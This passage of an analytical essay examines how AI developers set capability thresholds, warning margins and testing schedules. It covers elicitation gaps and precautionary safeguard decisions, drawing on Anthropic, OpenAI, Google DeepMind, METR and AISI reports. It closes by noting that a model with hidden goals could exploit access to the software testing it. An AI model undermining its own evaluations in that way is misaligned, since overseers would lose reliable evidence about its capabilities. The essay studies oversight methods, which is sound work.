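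These arguments hold only if each level is clearly defined and the response to it is prepared in advance. If a level depends on the word "significantly", people can come to interpret it differently without anyone editing the text. The same critical reading of OpenAI's framework also found that it did not yet specify how the company would respond to a Critical model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, just as a model was approaching the Critical level in cybersecurity.

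### The case for graded reports

A graded report gives the best estimate of a capability, its uncertainty and which way the capability is moving. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes estimates of the speed-up from autumn 2026: at least 1.5 times in one of Anthropic's system cards, about 1.7 in another, and about 1.9 once the data included recent unreleased models. A report that gave only the level would have read "not met" in all three cases. The estimates cover different sets of models, so they don't form a clean trend, but they would have shown a reader that the threshold was close.

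Graded reports also suit the way capabilities develop. Anthropic's first policy gave each model a single overall level, even though a model can be strong in biology and weak at AI research. In 2024 the company began attaching safeguards to particular capabilities. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

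In practice, the grades are often given in words. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning hidden harmful goals that affect a model's behaviour widely, is "very unlikely". Supporting claims use "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as a sudden change in capabilities as models grow. This is more informative than a level alone, but two readers could attach very different probabilities to "somewhat unlikely", and no action is required when a grade changes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

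OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. Reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to.

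### Two models on either side of a line

Suppose a policy requires strict safeguards for any model that scores 20% or more on a set of practice networks. Model A has a true success rate of 19% and model B has one of 21%. Each model attempts every network in its own random sample of 400 once, which is a large test by current standards. By chance, model A will score 20% or more in about 33% of such tests, and model B will score below 20% in about 29%. The test will classify both models correctly less than half the time, and about one time in ten it will misclassify both, so that only the weaker model gets the safeguards.

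Even when both models are classified correctly, the threshold can make the weaker model more dangerous in use. If the safeguards stop nine out of ten attacks, 100 attempts with model B would produce about two break-ins, and 100 attempts with the unprotected model A would produce 19, about nine times as many.

A graded report would give model A a score of about 19%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 23%, and model B about 21%, with an interval from 17% to 25%. Readers would see little reason to treat the models differently. But suppose each new model is two points better than the last. A test of this size would rarely show a significant difference between consecutive models, so each report could honestly describe the new model as about as safe as its predecessor. After ten releases, the success rate would have risen from 15% to 35%. A careful reader would notice the trend, but the developer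 would never have promised to act on it.

A developer can combine the two approaches by publishing the full estimate and promising strict safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval reaches 20%. Models A and B would then usually both get strict safeguards. This rule still has a sharp cutoff, but at a score of about 16%, where unnecessary safeguards are a more likely mistake than missing ones. Developers set warning thresholds below the level that concerns them for the same reason.

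### What "one level higher" means

Policy levels form at best an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. Critical ranks above High, but the size of the gap between them is undefined. The number of break-ins in 100 attempts is on a ratio scale, where equal steps represent equal amounts and zero means none, so 20 break-ins are twice as many as 10.

An average safety level isn't meaningful, because comparisons between averages depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the levels. If Microsoft's four levels are numbered 1 to 4, a developer with one Low model and one Critical model has an average of 2.5, the same as a developer with one Medium and one High. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and 10 keeps their order but changes the averages to 5.5 and 2.5. Counting the models that have reached at least High is valid, because the count doesn't depend on the numbering.

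When a developer places a model one level above the last, it believes the model fits a more demanding description, and stricter rules apply. The levels don't measure how much more dangerous the model is, and the step from Medium to High may not be as large as the step from High to Critical. As with any cut-off, a model can move up a level after a tiny improvement, or improve greatly without leaving its level.

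An AI system can even fit the description of a higher level without fitting that of a lower one. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns helping people with basic training create known threats, while its Critical level concerns helping experts create new ones. A specialised program for designing proteins might help an expert create a new pathogen but be useless to a beginner who can't operate it, so it would fit Critical but not High. This is less likely with a general-purpose chatbot, which explains things to beginners and experts alike.

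A higher level does not always mean more expected harm. Expected harm depends on how many people could misuse the ability, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Far more people have a science degree than belong to a well-funded weapons team, so a model at CB-1 could conceivably add more risk through its many potential users than through the few teams that CB-2 describes.

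Anthropic's threshold for AI research is different because it specifies a ratio, a doubling of the pace of progress. The company defines this as making as much progress in one year as the earlier trend would have produced in two. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years of progress would be an 81-fold gain, because the second year's ninefold gain multiplies the first. Simply doubling the ninefold gain to 18-fold would set the threshold far too low.

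A similar problem arises when researchers measure progress with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Suppose the index rises 15 points in a normal year and 30 points in the latest one. The pace has doubled only if a point represents the same amount of progress throughout the scale. If each of the newest points represents three quarters as much progress as an older one, progress is actually only 1.5 times as fast. Measuring how much sooner a model arrives than the old trend predicted doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Nobody can observe what progress would have been without AI's help, so researchers have to extend the old trend, and a straight-line extension again assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress.

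### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, kept capability thresholds but changed what follows from them. Under earlier versions, a model that crossed a threshold needed a defined set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. The rewrite made three main changes:

- Anthropic stopped listing exact safeguards for future capabilities. It now says that a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.
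- The company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.
- It introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that are not binding.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also says it remains free to pause in other cases.

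In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that fixed levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models were clearly close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, but neither these tests nor slower laboratory trials showed conclusively how high the risk was. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but says its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

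Ambiguous test results are a good reason for the rewrite's Risk Reports, which are meant to publish a company's evidence and doubts when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Ambiguity alone doesn't justify the rewrite's weaker promises, because Anthropic had already handled it by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. That was possible because the safeguards for that level were practical. For higher levels, Anthropic expected that some safeguards might be impossible without help from governments or other developers. It also argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The decision to make delays conditional on competitors therefore rests mainly on competition and the difficulty of the safeguards, and a perfect test would not have removed either problem.

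Stelling and colleagues had raised objections two months earlier that also apply to the new version. They warned that standards could fall across the industry if developers judge their risks against those of competitors, and that discretionary language makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. They also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic did publish its reasons and a record of changes.

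That record shows how unstable the thresholds have been. In February, CB-2 covered significant help with weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since a revision in May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace a rare specialist. The revision loosened the condition on damage and tightened the one on help, so a model's status could change even if the model didn't. Anthropic also revised the AI research threshold in April and July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

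The August *Risk Report* was an early test of the graded approach. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, although METR had doubts about the AI research threshold. But METR also concluded that the report's public version "overall understates" how much progress had accelerated, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If readers can't see the evidence, a graded report can mislead them as easily as a coarse level can.

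METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up, increasing the risk METR was worried about. This concern is reasonable, but it applies more to detailed reports than to levels, since a company can announce that it has reached a level without revealing how.

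METR's estimate also shows that a yes-or-no answer conveys little near a threshold. According to thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The low end would be well below Anthropic's threshold and the high end far above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed it.

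In Anthropic's new system, a coarse level still helps determine when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs a full outside review. The company must obtain one only if the report covers a model that it judges to have crossed the AI research threshold, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

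## Testing during development and the margin below a threshold

Engineers need time to build and check filters against misuse, or to move a model's weights to better-protected computers. If a developer first learns that a model is dangerous when it reaches a capability threshold, the model will have the capability without these safeguards until the work is finished. Developers therefore set a lower warning threshold, which alerts them before the model reaches the capability threshold.

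The margin below a threshold has to allow for models improving between tests and while the developer puts safeguards in place. It also has to allow for a score that is too low, either because the test may have drawn out less than the model can do or because of chance.

### Growth between tests

Suppose a policy requires strict safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. The developer tests its best model every three months and needs two months to prepare the safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning threshold. The next test comes three months later and the safeguards two months after that, so capability grows for five months before they are ready. The margin therefore has to be:

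margin = 2^((time between tests + time to act) / doubling time)

If horizons double every four months, the margin is 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, and the warning threshold can be no higher than about 17 hours. If they double every 89 days, five months contain 1.7 doublings, so the margin rises to about 3.3 and the warning threshold falls to about 12 hours.

Both rates come from recent measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives 89 days for models released since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed METR's data in May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months if the data include Claude Mythos Preview. AISI has also measured horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,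 safety researchers find* reports a similar study by the firm Lyptus Research. The choice among these figures changes the margin considerably:

| Measure | Doubling time | Margin for five months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.7 |
| METR, 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.2 |
| METR, 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days | 3.3 |
| METR's data, 80% horizon, since late 2024 (AISI's estimate) | 4 to 4.2 months | 2.3 to 2.4 |
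| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.1 |
| Lyptus Research, offensive cyber tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.8 |

The fastest rate is also one of the less certain. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, so part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. The rate since 2023 is based on more models, and METR gives it a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a margin between 1.9 and 2.7. Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results for models released up to April 2026, shows almost the same rate, 129 days.

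A warning threshold based on too slow a growth rate can fail to give any warning. A developer that relied on the trend since 2019 would set its warning threshold at about 23 hours. If its best model tested just below 23 hours and horizons then doubled every 89 days, the developer would have a model with a 40-hour horizon after about 69 days, three weeks before its next test.

### Forecasts that failed

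Several forecasts made around the start of 2026 erred in this direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calls predictions made only a month earlier "much too conservative". When they were made, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview was already close to the level the trend implied for December. The interval around that estimate is wide, but a developer relying on the old trend would have had much less time than it expected.

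In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. AISI presented its curve as a description of past results, not a prediction, but a developer that sets a warning threshold has to use the curve to predict future results.

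Forecasts can also be too early. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong described an exercise, probably held in late 2023, in which people with strong forecasting records estimated when leading models would reach Google DeepMind's critical levels. They expected models to reach some of the levels in 2025 or 2027. Google DeepMind judged that its leading model in November 2025 had reached none of them, so any forecast of 2025 was too early for its models.

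Capability also rises in steps as new models arrive, which a smooth trend does not show. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, so a single new model could use up nearly all of a 2.4-fold margin. Testing on a fixed schedule offers little protection against such a jump unless the developer also tests each new model before using it widely.

### How often developers test

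Some developers have scheduled their tests by growth in computing power instead of by date. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that the safety policies of the time called for new tests each time "effective compute" grew twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

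These factors can be converted into months. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithms together improve ninefold. If effective compute grows at that rate and horizons double every four months, the three rules would require these margins:

| Growth in effective compute before a new test | Time this takes | Margin, with two months to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 2.7 |
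| 4 times | 7.6 months | 5.3 |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 7.7 |

The longest interval requires nearly three times the margin of the shortest. A rule based on compute can also miss progress that needs little compute, such as better tools for running a model.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) ties testing to events rather than a fixed interval. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new leading model outside Google, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the model, it first checks for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully stronger and the change could undermine the reasons for considering the model's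 risk acceptable.

This approach schedules a test for the arrival of a new model, when a jump in capability is most likely. But without a maximum interval between full assessments, an outsider can't calculate how much capability might grow from one to the next, or whether the margin is large enough. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its warning thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. It describes these thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and gives no general figure for the distance.

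The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also spreads testing over a model's life. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of models that pose systemic risk run lighter tests at suitable trigger points early on, complete a full assessment and put safeguards in place before placing the model on the market, and continue to monitor it afterwards. The Code also calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable.

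Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical US government project, recommends that staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (such as every quarter), after a set increase in effective compute, and whenever any capability on a list appears. The regular reports catch gradual gains from better tools, the compute trigger catches an unusually large training run, and the list catches surprises between scheduled tests. She also calls for a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt development.

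### How much a test can leave undiscovered

Frequent tests don't help if they all understate the model's capabilities in the same way, and the elicitation gap can be large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Both scores were published on the day the model launched in September 2026.

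The difference came from the harness, the software that runs the model, shows it each new state of the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carried forward the notes the model chose to keep. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of dropping parts. The two headline scores are the best under each harness and come from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses used the "low" setting, the gap was larger, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

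OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth. The company has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

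ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because testing every company's model under the same conditions makes the ranking fair. A test for danger has a different purpose, so it should use the harness a capable attacker would use, even if that makes comparisons between models less fair.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but AISI has found that a token limit can lower scores on tests that do. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per cyber task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 always succeeded at five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Success rates without the limit are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, so nobody knows how much the limit lowers it.

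AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, on its simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models benefit most from the extra tokens. So if a developer keeps the same token limit from year to year, its elicitation gap will tend to widen, and a margin that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for the next one.

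Better elicitation can raise test results as much as a better model does. Phuong said that a few weeks of work on elicitation raised Google DeepMind's results on dangerous-capability tests by about 30%. Moving from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took two or three months, had raised most of those results by about 20%. These figures date from 2024 and come without details, so they are only a rough guide to current models.

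Changing the harness does not always have a large effect. When METR moved from its own testing software to a widely used alternative, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the larger task set introduced in January 2026, METR tested three models with both systems and found very little difference. Large gaps seem more likely when a harness doesn't provide something the model relies on, such as its memory or enough tokens to finish.

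### Adding up the margin

The elicitation gap and measurement error can be added to the earlier example. Suppose that better elicitation would raise the model's horizon by half, a figure chosen only for illustration. For measurement error, METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a realistic figure, since the upper end of its 95% interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. If horizons double every four months, each part of the margin is also equivalent to a certain amount of time:

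| What the margin covers | Factor | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests | 1.7 | 3 months |
| Two months to put safeguards in place | 1.4 | 2 months |
| Elicitation gap | 1.5 | 2.3 months |
| Measurement error | 2.3 | 4.8 months |
| All four together | about 8 | about 12 months |

For a capability threshold of 40 hours, the warning threshold would be just under five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 5.3 hours, would have exceeded the warning threshold.

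About seven of the twelve months come from weaknesses in the test. A developer that tested monthly instead of quarterly would save two months. It would save slightly more by adding enough long tasks to bring the upper end of the interval down to 1.5 times the estimate. Preparing safeguards in advance would also reduce the time to act.

With a margin of a year, users may have to put up with stricter filters long before they are necessary, and a company under commercial pressure may start to ignore such an early alarm. The calculation is also deliberately cautious, because it assumes that the model only just missed the previous alarm and that its true horizon is at the top of the interval. But it doesn't allow for a sudden jump or an unexpectedly fast trend, and both occurred in early 2026.

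Another advantage of a lower warning threshold is that the test may be more accurate there. With the tasks it used until autumn 2026, METR could measure a five-hour time horizon fairly well, but not a 40-hour one.

### Google DeepMind's alarms in practice

Google DeepMind calls its warning thresholds "alert thresholds". They are meant to allow for the chance that a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the company may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but it also lets the company move a threshold because it is inconvenient.

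Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the alert threshold worked for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach it, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it in November 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that neither model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer one.

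These two results reveal little about the remaining distance, because scores were almost at the ceiling on the older set and at the floor on the newer one. A model that fails all 13 challenges could still have a success probability of up to about 21% on challenges of that kind. Once successive models have all reached an alert threshold, reaching it again provides no new information, so the developer needs another threshold closer to the critical level.

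Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biology. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The company then revised its framework, including the definition of the biology alert threshold, to focus more directly on real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting.

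The new definition may well be better, since biology questions are only weak evidence about real harm. But a reader who saw the alarm switch off might wrongly conclude that the newer model knew less. A developer could prevent this by applying both definitions to both models when it changes the definition.

The next step came in October 2026 with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its conclusion that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biology. For cyberattacks, this finding came at least eleven months after the first alert, longer than the five months allowed for in the earlier example, so the alert gave useful notice in this case. But one case can't show that the margin would be large enough for a faster jump, and "approaching" a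 level is a weaker finding than reaching it.

### Early signals from unfinished and smaller models

A developer can gain time by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training. Such testing is essential where a policy requires safeguards during development, as OpenAI's does for its Critical level. But an early checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model, or just worse at following instructions and using tools.

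After testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. It also completed the 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten. A developer that had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

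Google DeepMind and its outside testers ran their full biology tests on an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro. The company then compared that version with the final one on general benchmarks and ran limited additional biology tests on the final version. It found no sign that it needed to repeat the whole assessment. This approach saves time, but it works only if the general benchmarks or the limited biology tests would reveal any important change in the dangerous skill.

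Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can show whether a weak model has abilities it doesn't yet display. Suppose a checkpoint fails all 200 of a developer's practice break-ins. The developer trains it on a few hundred worked solutions to other break-ins and tests it again on networks it has not seen. If it now succeeds on 30, the original score of zero understated what the model could do with a little more training. The finished model might show the same ability without this fine-tuning.

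The training may also have taught the model something new. To check, the developer can give a clearly weaker model the same training. If that model still fails every task, the examples alone can't explain the first model's success. The developer can also vary the number of examples. A large improvement after 20 examples suggests that the model already had most of the skill, while a slow improvement over thousands suggests that the training taught it. This distinction matters for forecasting the next model, but it matters less for judging a model with public weights, because an attacker could do the same training.

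A success in a small or unfinished model is a good reason to raise the alarm. A failure, even after fine-tuning, is much weaker evidence and a poor reason to cancel the next test, because an ability may appear only later in training or, by chance, in one model and not in another of the same size. Counting very rare successes, as PassUntil does, can provide another early signal, but only if it is practical to run many attempts.

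The doubling times measured between released models don't apply within a single training run. If a run raises a model's horizon from 12 hours to 40 in two months, the horizon doubles about every five weeks, and a developer that tests every three months could miss the entire rise. Weekly tests alone would not be enough, because preparing safeguards takes two months, as long as the run itself. The developer would have to start preparing before the run began, or be willing to pause it when a checkpoint triggered the alarm.

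## Decisions when a test cannot rule a capability out

A developer can test on schedule, with a wide margin, and still not know on release day whether its model has crossed a threshold. It then has to choose safeguards without knowing whether it has.

### A decision rule

Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of stricter safeguards, and H the harm they would avoid if it has. The developer pays C either way, and on average avoids harm worth P × H. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost when P × H is greater than C, or:

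P > C / H

If the harm avoided would be 50 times the cost, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever P is above 2%.

A test result changes P. Suppose that the developer puts the probability at 10% before testing (the prior), and that its test has a detection rate of 80%. The test also raises a false alarm for 10% of models below the threshold. Out of 1,000 models in this position, the results would be:

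| | Test raises the alarm | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models above the threshold | 80 | 20 |
| 900 models below the threshold | 90 | 810 |

Of the 830 models in which the test finds nothing, 20 have crossed the threshold, so a model with a clean result has a 2.4% chance of having crossed it. Under the 2% rule, the developer should apply the safeguards even though the test found nothing. With a detection rate of 95%, the test would miss only five models, and the chance after a clean result would be 0.6%. The developer could then release the model with ordinary safeguards.

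Reducing false alarms barely helps to rule a capability out. Even if the test with an 80% detection rate never raised a false alarm, a clean result would leave a 2.2% chance that the model has the capability. Lowering the cut-off for a positive result helps more. If this raises the detection rate to 95% and the false alarm rate to 30%, a clean result leaves a 0.8% chance.

The prior matters much more:

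| Probability before the test | After a clean result, 80% detection rate | After a clean result, 95% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 18% | 5.3% |

A test that could rule out a capability in last year's model may therefore be unable to rule it out in this year's, even though it is just as sensitive. At a prior of 50%, the developer would need a detection rate of just over 98% for a negative result to bring the probability that the model has the capability below 2%.

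A second negative result helps only if the second test could detect a capability that the first missed. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a model has the capability. Negative results from two independent tests, each with a detection rate of 80%, would reduce that probability to under 0.5%. If both tests rely on the same poor prompts, the second adds almost no evidence.

Developers can't calculate most of these numbers. Nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure a detection rate, and estimates of H are guesses. But the rule does show the assumptions behind a decision. A developer that skips the safeguards after a clean result from the 80% test is assuming that the safeguards would cost more than 2.4% of the harm they could prevent.

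### Two precautionary releases in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It decided to use them before the tests were finished. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to start improving them early. It also observes that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it.

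Anthropic set explicit cut-offs for one test, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times), and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (2.53 times). Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times and significantly higher from 5 times.

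Opus 4 was below the lower cut-off of 2.8 times, yet Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the capability out. The uncertainty in the result supports that caution. Anthropic gives margins of 11 to 13 points around the averages. If these describe the spread among participants, the 95% interval for Opus 4 runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times, which includes the cut-off. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5 times, which excludes it, and Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards. If the margins are standard errors instead, both intervals are much wider and include the cut-off, so this trial alone could not have ruled the capability out for Sonnet 4 either.

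The trial's control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the cut-off of a 5-times uplift.

Other biology tests of Opus 4 gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the capability out and scores above 80% as a sign of its presence. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. However, Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Together, the tests could show that Opus 4 was stronger than earlier models and well below the next threshold up, but not whether it had crossed the nearer one.

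Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. It got the best score so far at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert. On ten questions that required an extensive literature search, it answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. If the agent were no better than o3, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time.

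OpenAI argued mainly from the trend. Its previous models were already close to the High level, and although each recent gain looked minor by itself, enough of them would bring a model to that level. This reasoning is sound, because comparing each model only with the one before it can miss slow drift. In the decision rule, P can rise by a point or two with each release and eventually pass C/H without any single striking test result. But OpenAI did not say how large the accumulated gain was, so an outsider can't tell why this release changed the decision.

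Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the approach to other developers.

### Tests that can only rule out

In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to be rated at that level. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently. It used one benchmark to test each skill. OpenAI considers the three skills necessary but not sufficient for a real attack, so it could rule out the High level if a model failed any benchmark,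 but a model that passed all three might still be unable to carry out such an attack.

Every earlier model had failed at least one of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of them, so the results were no longer evidence that the model was below the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule that level out.

The improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was uneven. The two models did equally well on capture-the-flag puzzles. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the score rose from 87% to 90%. That is a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each), which chance could easily produce. The clearest gain was on OpenAI's simulated networks, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. The models' results differed on six scenarios, and the new model solved five of them. If the two were equally good, the new model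 would solve at least five of those six about 11% of the time.

Other evidence gave reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in the firm's CyScenarioBench. OpenAI's simulated networks also lacked defenders who might notice and stop an intruder, although its definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened targets". The tests therefore could not show that the model had reached the High level, but their results meant that OpenAI could no longer rule it out.

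### A survey in place of a benchmark

Anthropic ran into the same limit with Claude Opus 4.6, also in February 2026. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and the model roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

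METR examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Under a rule that requires safeguards when the chance exceeds 2%, the survey couldn't justify leaving them out even if everyone answered "unlikely".

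Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, any corrections were likely to lower the estimate. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's introduction also told staff that the company would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out.

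Other evidence left room for doubt. On one automated test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance. Some respondents thought the model might already meet the threshold if given powerful enough tools. Anthropic had also used the model to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a model with hidden goals could exploit such access.

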